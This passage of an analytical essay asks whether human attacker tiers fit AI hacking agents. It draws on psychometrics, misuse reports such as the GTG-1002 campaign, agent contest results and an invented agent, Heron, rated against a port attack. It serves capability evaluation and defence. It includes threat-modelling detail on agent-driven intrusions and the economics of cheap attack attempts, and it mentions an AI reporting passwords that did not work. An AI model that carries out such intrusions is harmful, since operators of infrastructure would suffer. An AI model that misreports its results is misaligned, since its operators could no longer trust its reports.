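Even without a deliberate display, investigators are more likely to catch careless attackers. AWS learned so much about its attacker because the attacker had left plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server. Suppose 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones use AI, and investigators catch half of the careless groups but only 5% of the careful ones. Then 50 of their 55 cases (91%) will involve careless groups, and a reader might conclude that nearly all attackers who use AI are careless, though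 only half are.

A developer's records also cover only the use of its own models, and they leave out anyone who runs a downloaded model on private computers.

Published cases also tend to be more dramatic than typical ones. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable it has found. The larger set of 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Only 54 of them (6.5%) had used AI to move through a network after breaking in, while most of the accounts had used it for preparation, such as writing malware.

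In the same data, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). This suggests a person's own tier is a weak guide to how dangerous they are with AI. Selection may have weakened the correlation, though, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose malicious activity was detailed enough to classify. If people who were neither skilled nor dangerous rarely left that much detail, the sample leaves out most of them. The risk score also measures how concerning the misuse was, whether or not any attack succeeded.

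The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Unlike RAND's trial, in which some participants worked without AI, these records have no comparison group, so nobody knows what GTG-1002 would have achieved without AI. Klein's team of ten and AWS's "significantly larger and more skilled team" are informed guesses about who would have been needed. A state group might have assigned ten people and breached the same organisations, in which case the AI saved labour without changing the result.

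The hackers in Anthropic's September report also used weaker models than the Mythos version that completed AISI's 32-step range. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's outputs, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026.

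## Whether one ordered scale fits an uneven set of skills

A tier summarises an attacker well only if attackers who can do harder things can also do easier ones. A planner who hears that a gang finds unknown flaws in software will assume that it can also exploit known flaws and tell whether a password works. The model in the GTG-1002 campaign kept track of its intrusions for days but still reported passwords that didn't work.

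### The ordering assumption

Statisticians call a set of tasks with this property a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Suppose an evaluator sets three tasks:

1. Run a published attack on a server that nobody has updated.
2. Click through an unfamiliar payroll program to find out who approves payments.
3. Break an encryption scheme that the company invented itself.

Each task is scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If people find each of three tasks harder than the one before, their results will be 000, 100, 110 or 111. The total is then enough to reconstruct the pattern, since anyone who scores 2 has done the first two tasks.

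If three skills are each marked 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, an AI agent may score 101 and a person 110. Both total 2, but the company's encryption would stop only the person. The agent breaks it in minutes, though it gets lost in the payroll program's menus.

One agent in Tang and colleagues' university contest solved a larger share of the hard puzzles than of the medium ones. The agent, built at New York University and running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved five of nine easy puzzles, one of six medium ones and one of two hard ones. Two hard puzzles are too few to prove much. If the medium and hard puzzles were equally difficult for the agent, its two successes among those eight would include at least one hard puzzle 46% of the time.

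Results on single puzzles are clearer than averages by category. About 92% of the combinations of agent and model solved a logic puzzle that only 44% of human teams solved. Tang and colleagues also report that people did better than agents at reverse engineering, but their category averages need careful reading. One average shows agents leading by 56 percentage points on a group of puzzles, even though no agent solved more than 40% of them.

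Obstacles that are trivial for a person sometimes stopped an agent. One program opened a window and asked for a password, but the agent's machine had no display, and the agent used up its whole budget trying to make the window appear. When its developers tried again, a person told the agent to read the code instead, gave it a word list that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it look more widely through the code. The agent then reproduced thousands of calls to a random number generator and recovered the password. With this kind of help, it solved two of the five puzzles it had failed, which was enough for first place in the contest.

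Solving times are uneven too. *CAI* (2025), a test by an agent's developers using older models, compares the agent's speed with people's. The agent was 799 times as fast as people on very easy puzzles, slightly slower on easy ones, 11 times as fast on medium ones, and slower on the two hardest levels. A few extreme puzzles could produce these ratios, but if the agent and people found the same puzzles hard, the agent's advantage would probably decline more steadily as difficulty rose.

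### A formula with room for luck

People also score 101 now and then, because they get lucky or tired. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that testers developed for human exams, allows for this by predicting chances:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ is the test taker's ability, and b is the task's difficulty on the same scale. The number a sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. As a grows, the results approach a perfect Guttman scale.

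METR's time horizons use the same curve. If θ is the logarithm of a model's 50% horizon h, and b is the logarithm of the time t that a person needs, the formula becomes 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵃ). Evaluators normally estimate b from which test-takers solved which tasks, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) bases it on human time. A horizon therefore relies on ranking tasks by their difficulty for people, and any errors in the human times carry over into it.

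The formula often fits AI results well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses a version with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task. When one success and one failure are picked at random, this version gives the success a higher predicted chance of success about 94% of the time, though very easy and very hard tasks can make such a score easier to reach.

*CWE-bench* (2026) fits a similar version, the Rasch model, to the results of 11 current agents on 250 security tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two others form the top group, with a 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty. The chance is 61% for the middle group and 42% for the lower group. On a task one unit harder, the predicted chances for the three groups fall to 55%, 37% and 21%.

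In this model, the groups must keep the same order on every task. It has only one ability value (θ) per agent and one difficulty value (b) per task, so it can't represent an agent that is good at encryption and bad at menus, and a consistent 101 pattern would look like luck. None of the 11 test takers were people, so it's unknown whether the scale would fit people.

### Measurement invariance

An exam measures two groups in the same way if people of equal ability have the same chance on each question, whichever group they belong to. The term for this is measurement invariance. In symbols, for a score X, a true ability ξ and a group g:

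F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

According to *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), populations can be compared only if knowing someone's group adds nothing to the prediction once the evaluator knows their ability. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces a version of this condition for single exam questions to 1979, when researchers wanted to find questions that were unfair to some groups of people.

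Suppose payroll menus and home-made encryption swap places in difficulty for agents. With a = 2 and θ = 0.5 for both a person and an agent, the formula gives:

| Task | b for people | b for agents | Person's chance | Agent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published attack | −1 | −1 | 95% | 95% |
| Payroll program | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Encryption | 1 | 0 | 27% | 73% |

The person and the agent can each expect to solve 1.95 tasks, so an evaluator who sees only totals would rate them equal. But the agent is nearly three times as likely as the person to break the encryption. A θ of 0.5 therefore represents different abilities in the person and the agent, as would a tier based on it.

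Evaluators cannot detect a difference that affects every task equally. If all three tasks were one unit harder for agents, the agents would look one unit less able. A task stands out only if it is unusually hard or easy for one group compared with the other tasks.

Consistent scores don't rule out the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language models given a human personality questionnaire tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers lacked the structure found in people's answers, even where a standard measure of consistency looked good. Although personality differs from hacking skill, an evaluator could likewise mistake consistent scores on a set of hacking puzzles for evidence that one scale fits.

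### Evidence for one general ability

The best argument for a single scale comes from factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation among test takers one number could explain. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40–60% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

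Earlier results were more mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one study in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation and another that found three separate factors in 29 models. But *GIM* (2026) again supports a single scale. Each model's ability on different kinds of question was mostly close to its overall ability, and the models' ranking mostly stayed the same, apart from a few specialities such as spatial puzzles.

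The choice of benchmarks affects these percentages. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between scores on a coding test and on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge, was only 0.04. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks behind the 90%. Those five test knowledge, mathematics, science and writing short programs. None requires an agent to stay hidden or keep a second way into a network.

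A mixed sample can also exaggerate a general factor. Vocabulary, height and long-jump distance would show a strong general factor in a sample of children aged five to fifteen, because all three increase with age. A sample that includes both small, old models and large, new ones will likewise tend to show every skill rising together.

More important, a general factor among models describes only how they differ from each other. Suppose every agent scored 30 points lower on menu tasks than a person with the same overall skill. Subtracting 30 from every agent's menu-task score leaves all the correlations unchanged, so the factor could still explain 90% of the variation among agents despite this gap.

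There is some evidence that models share a profile of this kind. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds that AI systems have broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses, but differ in overall ability. Language and memory for facts are among their strongest abilities. Their weakest include planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, which people acquire as babies.

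*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) finds a cumulative order of skills among agents doing office tasks. Weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning. One of them, asked to find customers in the gold loyalty tier, searched for a customer whose ID was "gold". Stronger models had largely mastered these skills and failed mainly at working out what the context implied. Many new office workers would have trouble in the opposite order, because they start with common sense but still have to learn the software. Agents could therefore fit a single ordered scale whose levels a planner couldn't match to levels of human skill.

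Models also differ on individual security flaws. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three of its attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. A smaller model that had done well on a different flaw described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios". Three attempts per model is a small test, and one of the two companies behind these comparisons is a vendor.

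### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Uneven benchmark scores don't settle whether one scale fits AI agents' skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published results on 11 security benchmarks, which range from 0.2% to 78.8%. Much of that spread may come from the tests, since the results differ even between two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles (55% and 22%). Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the agents' skills are uneven or the tests differ in difficulty.

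Comparing what people and language models find difficult requires a difficulty ranking for each. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treats a group of language models as students, fits a Rasch model to their answers to estimate how difficult each question is for them, and correlates the resulting ranking with the one for people. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

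Agreement between models and people ranges from close to weak. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), models ranked six types of misleading sentence in much the same order as people did. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation between them averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.30 to 0.57 for individual models.

*RIDE* (2025) gives a similar figure for 2,000 mathematics questions and 35 models. Its results imply that, given two human difficulty levels, the models will do worse on the harder one about three times in four. By contrast, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds little or no positive correlation between human and model difficulty on most of its question sets. On MMLU-Pro, some measures of human difficulty had a slight negative correlation with model difficulty.

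None of these studies is about hacking, and their measures of human difficulty vary in quality. Together with the contest results, they suggest that tasks rank partly the same way by difficulty for people and for agents. That may be enough to predict an agent's average performance over many tasks. But a planner who relies on a tier assumes that an agent has a particular skill because it has shown a harder one, and a partial match is a poor basis for that assumption.

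### One profile, three tiers

Suppose testers rate a newer version of Heron, the invented agent from the port example, on Wells and Hoover's nine rows. A 1 means minimal and a 4 means advanced. The last column gives the port crew's ratings before it bribed the shift supervisor:

| Row | Heron | What Heron's rating means | Port crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| General systems | 3 | Finds unknown flaws in common software | 3 |
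| Target's network | 2 | Knows what an ordinary user knows | 3 |
| Target's operations | 1 | Knows what an outsider can find | 2 |
| Hardware | 2 | Uses tens of thousands of dollars of equipment | 2 |
| Software | 3 | Writes custom tools, including rootkits | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Directly controls public infrastructure | 2 |
| Planning | 3 | Organises operations against chosen systems | 3 |
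| Procedures | 1 | Shows no stealth | 2 |
| Persistence | 4 | Works round the clock | 3 |

In ascending order, Heron's ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Heron is tier 1 if the lowest rating decides, tier 2 if the median does, and tier 4 if the highest does. The mean is 2.3, but using it would treat the step from free tools to commercial software as equal to the step from organised operations to synchronised ones, and the table gives only the order of the tiers, not the distances between them.

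The crew comes out as 2, 3 and 3. It ranks above Heron by the lowest row or the median, but below Heron by the highest. Neither matches or beats the other on every row, so their skills alone don't settle which should rank higher, and the order depends on the merging rule.

Grading an agent by its lowest row makes sense when every phase of the attack has to succeed. At the port, for example, an attacker with no stealth soon sets off an alarm. The highest row suits attacks where one strength is enough. A thief who will rob any company can limit Heron to networks that nobody watches, where its rating for procedures hardly matters.

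The median protects against a mistake in one row, but it gives no extra weight to the row that would make an attack fail. Suppose Heron's developer adds stealth tools that raise Heron's rating for procedures from 1 to 3. Its median rises to 3, but its lowest rating stays at 1 because it still has little information about the target's operations. For the port, the new stealth could be the most important change in the table.

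Low ratings also tend to have weaker evidence behind them, so the lowest-row rule depends on the ratings an evaluator should trust least. Finding an unknown flaw shows that an agent can do it, but an agent may fail only because it had poor tools. Petrov and Volkov note that many studies underestimated AI and that later work got far better results. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe.

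A planner can avoid merging by listing the scores a particular attack requires. Robbing an unwatched network might require a 2 for general systems, software and infrastructure, and a 1 for everything else. Heron meets all of these requirements. If the port attack also requires a 2 for operations and procedures, the crew qualifies but Heron fails on both rows. This takes more work than reading off a tier, because someone has to write the requirements for each type of attack.

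*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a version of the statistical model that replaces θ with a list of abilities, which each task weights differently. The usual form adds the weighted abilities together. If a task weights coding and stealth equally, an agent with 3 for coding and −3 for stealth has the same predicted chance of success as one with 0 for both. That prediction would probably be wrong on a network with alert defenders, because coding skill wouldn't stop them from detecting the agent.

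### Speed, copies and cost

Higher-tier human attackers tend to have more staff and money. The Defense Science Board could use the number of simultaneous operations to separate Tier VI from Tier V because only a rich organisation could employ enough people to run many at once. Heron has no stealth, but anyone who can pay for the computing can run a thousand copies of it.

Adding copies of Heron also helps less than adding people to a crew. A new crew member usually knows something the others don't, whereas another copy of Heron has the same gaps. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of recognising a decoy machine, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will, but ten copies of Heron will all miss it if Heron never recognises that type of decoy. An operator could fill some gaps by mixing models, since one may find a flaw that another misses.

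Speed is a poor guide to rank for similar reasons. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that processing speed, a standard part of human ability tests, isn't very informative about AI systems. The best agent in Tang and colleagues' contest needed about four hours of running time, summed across the puzzles. Its operator could have finished sooner by running all the puzzles at once, but the agent would have been no more skilled.

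Cost matters more to defenders. An attack pays on average if its chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of trying:

p × gain > cost

Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers, because low-cost attempts can pay off even if few succeed. Suppose a successful attack brings in $50,000. If each attempt takes $1,000 of a person's time, at least 2% of attempts have to succeed to break even. If an agent's attempt costs $10, 0.02% is enough. They assume that the attacker wants profit from any victims at all and that failed attempts cost almost nothing. Neither assumption fits a state that needs to close one particular seaport.

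A tier doesn't show how many organisations an attacker can strike, because the scales assume that anyone who can strike thousands either uses crude methods, such as mass email, or is rich. Heron might strike thousands without crude methods or much money, so a planner would want its cost per attempt listed beside its skills.

### What an agent has to borrow

Other parts of the human scales describe things that no model has by itself. The top rating for infrastructure is covert access at close range, which requires someone near the machine. A model also doesn't come with Tier VI's spies or the long-established access behind an OC5 operation. Supplier access is a partial exception, because an agent that broke into a software company could hide code in the company's updates, as the SolarWinds attackers did, without visiting a factory.

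*Mapping the Cyber Terrain* (Bodeau, Graubart and Heinbockel, 2013), a report from the research organisation MITRE, distinguishes an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Capability includes resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. Intent includes the consequences an adversary wants to avoid, such as detection or retribution. Tests of an agent mostly cover skill and some knowledge. Whoever runs the agent usually supplies the rest, including the fear of getting caught that deterrence relies on.

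So a planner needs a rating for the operator and agent together. This could be the higher of their two ratings on each row. A student who rates 1 on every row would rise on seven of them by using Heron. The port crew would rise only on persistence, from 3 to 4.

This doesn't work for stealth, because the worse of the two may determine the pair's rating. If Heron sets off an alarm, the crew's care is wasted, and the pair's rating for procedures falls from 2 to 1. Under the lowest-row rule, the crew would drop a tier by renting an agent. In practice, the crew would probably keep Heron away from the steps where stealth matters, but the student may not know how to make that judgement.

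### Uneven people and coarse labels

Human attackers are uneven too. After the bribe, the port crew scored 4 for knowledge of operations and 2 for hardware. The factor studies even suggest that people's ability-test results follow one general factor less closely than models' results do. A defender of the tiers might ask why agents need anything more elaborate if planners can accept tiers for people.

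Human groups can repair their gaps, and planners have seen them do it. A gang that can't write Dutch, for example, can hire someone who can. Money also affects the other rows of the table, so a planner who knows that a group is rich can guess a good deal about its staff and tools. Nobody has shown that a similar link holds for agents. Agents' gaps can also close suddenly. The New York University agent failed both web puzzles largely because its network tool couldn't keep an interactive session going, and a software update could fix that.

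An agent's strengths can also hide its weaknesses from testers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls this a "capability contortion" and gives the example of AI systems that search documents to make up for weak memory. On a cyber range without defenders, an agent's speed can hide its lack of stealth.

Still, the objection is partly right, because tiers also mislead planners about human attackers. RAND's OC3 puts ransomware gangs and angry employees in one class, although they require different defenses. This seems to be a better reason to describe human attackers with profiles than to sort agents into tiers.

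Some decisions may also need only a coarse label. An official deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards wants a yes or a no, and a rule such as "any row at 4" would provide one. If the rule flags Heron for the wrong reason, a review can correct the error. A detailed profile might not be worth the effort for a decision like this.

A single tier could, however, mislead a planner choosing a port's protections. A port that prepared for a tier 2 attacker might have nobody on duty at night, and one that prepared for tier 4 might spend heavily on catching attackers who hide well. Heron's profile points to ordinary alarms with someone on duty at night to answer them, a cheaper option that none of the three tiers would have led the planner to choose.

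### Reporting the profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes reporting uneven abilities separately. For each of ten mental faculties, evaluators would test a sample of people and report the share that the AI outperforms. Under a similar method, Heron might be rated "better than 80% of professionals at finding flaws, better than 5% at avoiding detection". These figures share a unit, unlike Wells and Hoover's ratings. Both figures depend on who is in the sample, as percentiles in hacking contests do.

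Under the proposal, each figure also needs a measure of uncertainty, because an AI system's results can vary widely when it repeats a task. A row the test didn't cover should stay blank. Entering a 1 for stealth because the test range had no alarms would record missing evidence as a weakness, and a planner might rely on that score.

A profile also needs its conditions. Bodeau and colleagues point out that claims about security often contain hidden assumptions about the threat. They ask whether the test environment matches the one the claim assumes, and whether both match the real world. For an agent, the conditions should at least include the budget and the defenders. A usable entry might read:

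The May 3 version of Heron reached the crane controls in 12 of 40 attempts, at 100 million tokens (about $90) per attempt. It started with an ordinary user's account, and the two analysts on duty were allowed to close accounts.

Without the analysts, the 12 could become 35. Zhang's proposal to set the attacker's profile before testing would help prevent developers from choosing the conditions after seeing the results.

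### Red teams and agents on one range

Profiles would be easier to connect to human tiers if people and agents attacked the same network. The Defense Department already certifies red teams, and evaluators already run agents on ranges, so a joint test would mostly combine existing pieces:

1. Build a range with live defenders, several ways in and steps that test as many of the nine rows as possible.
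2. Have certified red teams attack it without AI, each playing an attacker of a stated tier, and log every action.
3. Run the agents with the same starting access, the same rules for defenders and a stated budget.
4. Estimate the difficulty of each step separately for people and agents.
5. Use the steps that work the same way for both groups to place them on one scale.
6. Report the other steps separately, as particular strengths or gaps.

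Exam designers call the shared steps in point 5 anchors. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial, describes two standard ways to find the steps that don't qualify. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test takers by total score and compares the two groups within each band. The other method fits the item response formula twice, once with shared difficulties and once with separate ones, and compares the likelihoods L of the results:

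G² = 2 ln(L_separate / L_shared)

A large value means that sharing the difficulties fits the results badly.

Suppose ten teams and ten agents get about equally far overall, but eight teams and only three agents succeed on the step with the payroll program. The teams' odds of success are 8 to 2 and the agents' are 3 to 7, which gives an odds ratio of about 9.3. Although this ratio is large, luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. On a 32-step range, a tester who flagged every such split could expect about two false alarms.

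Running the agents more times would be easy, but recruiting more certified teams would be hard, and even ten is a lot to ask for. The tutorial also warns that neither method explains why a step is harder for one group, so the evaluator would have to read the logs to learn whether the agents misread the menus or lacked a display.

Red teams portray states poorly, so a joint range could anchor the lower and middle tiers but not the top. Some rows would also stay empty, because a red team's rules often put certain actions out of bounds, as Bodeau and colleagues note, and few organisers would let a team blackmail a technician. Bodeau and colleagues also warn that the more specific a test environment is, the less widely its results apply. A range modelled on one port might contain an unusual payroll program that defeats every agent, and testers would need a second and third network to tell whether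 the agents or the program caused the failures.
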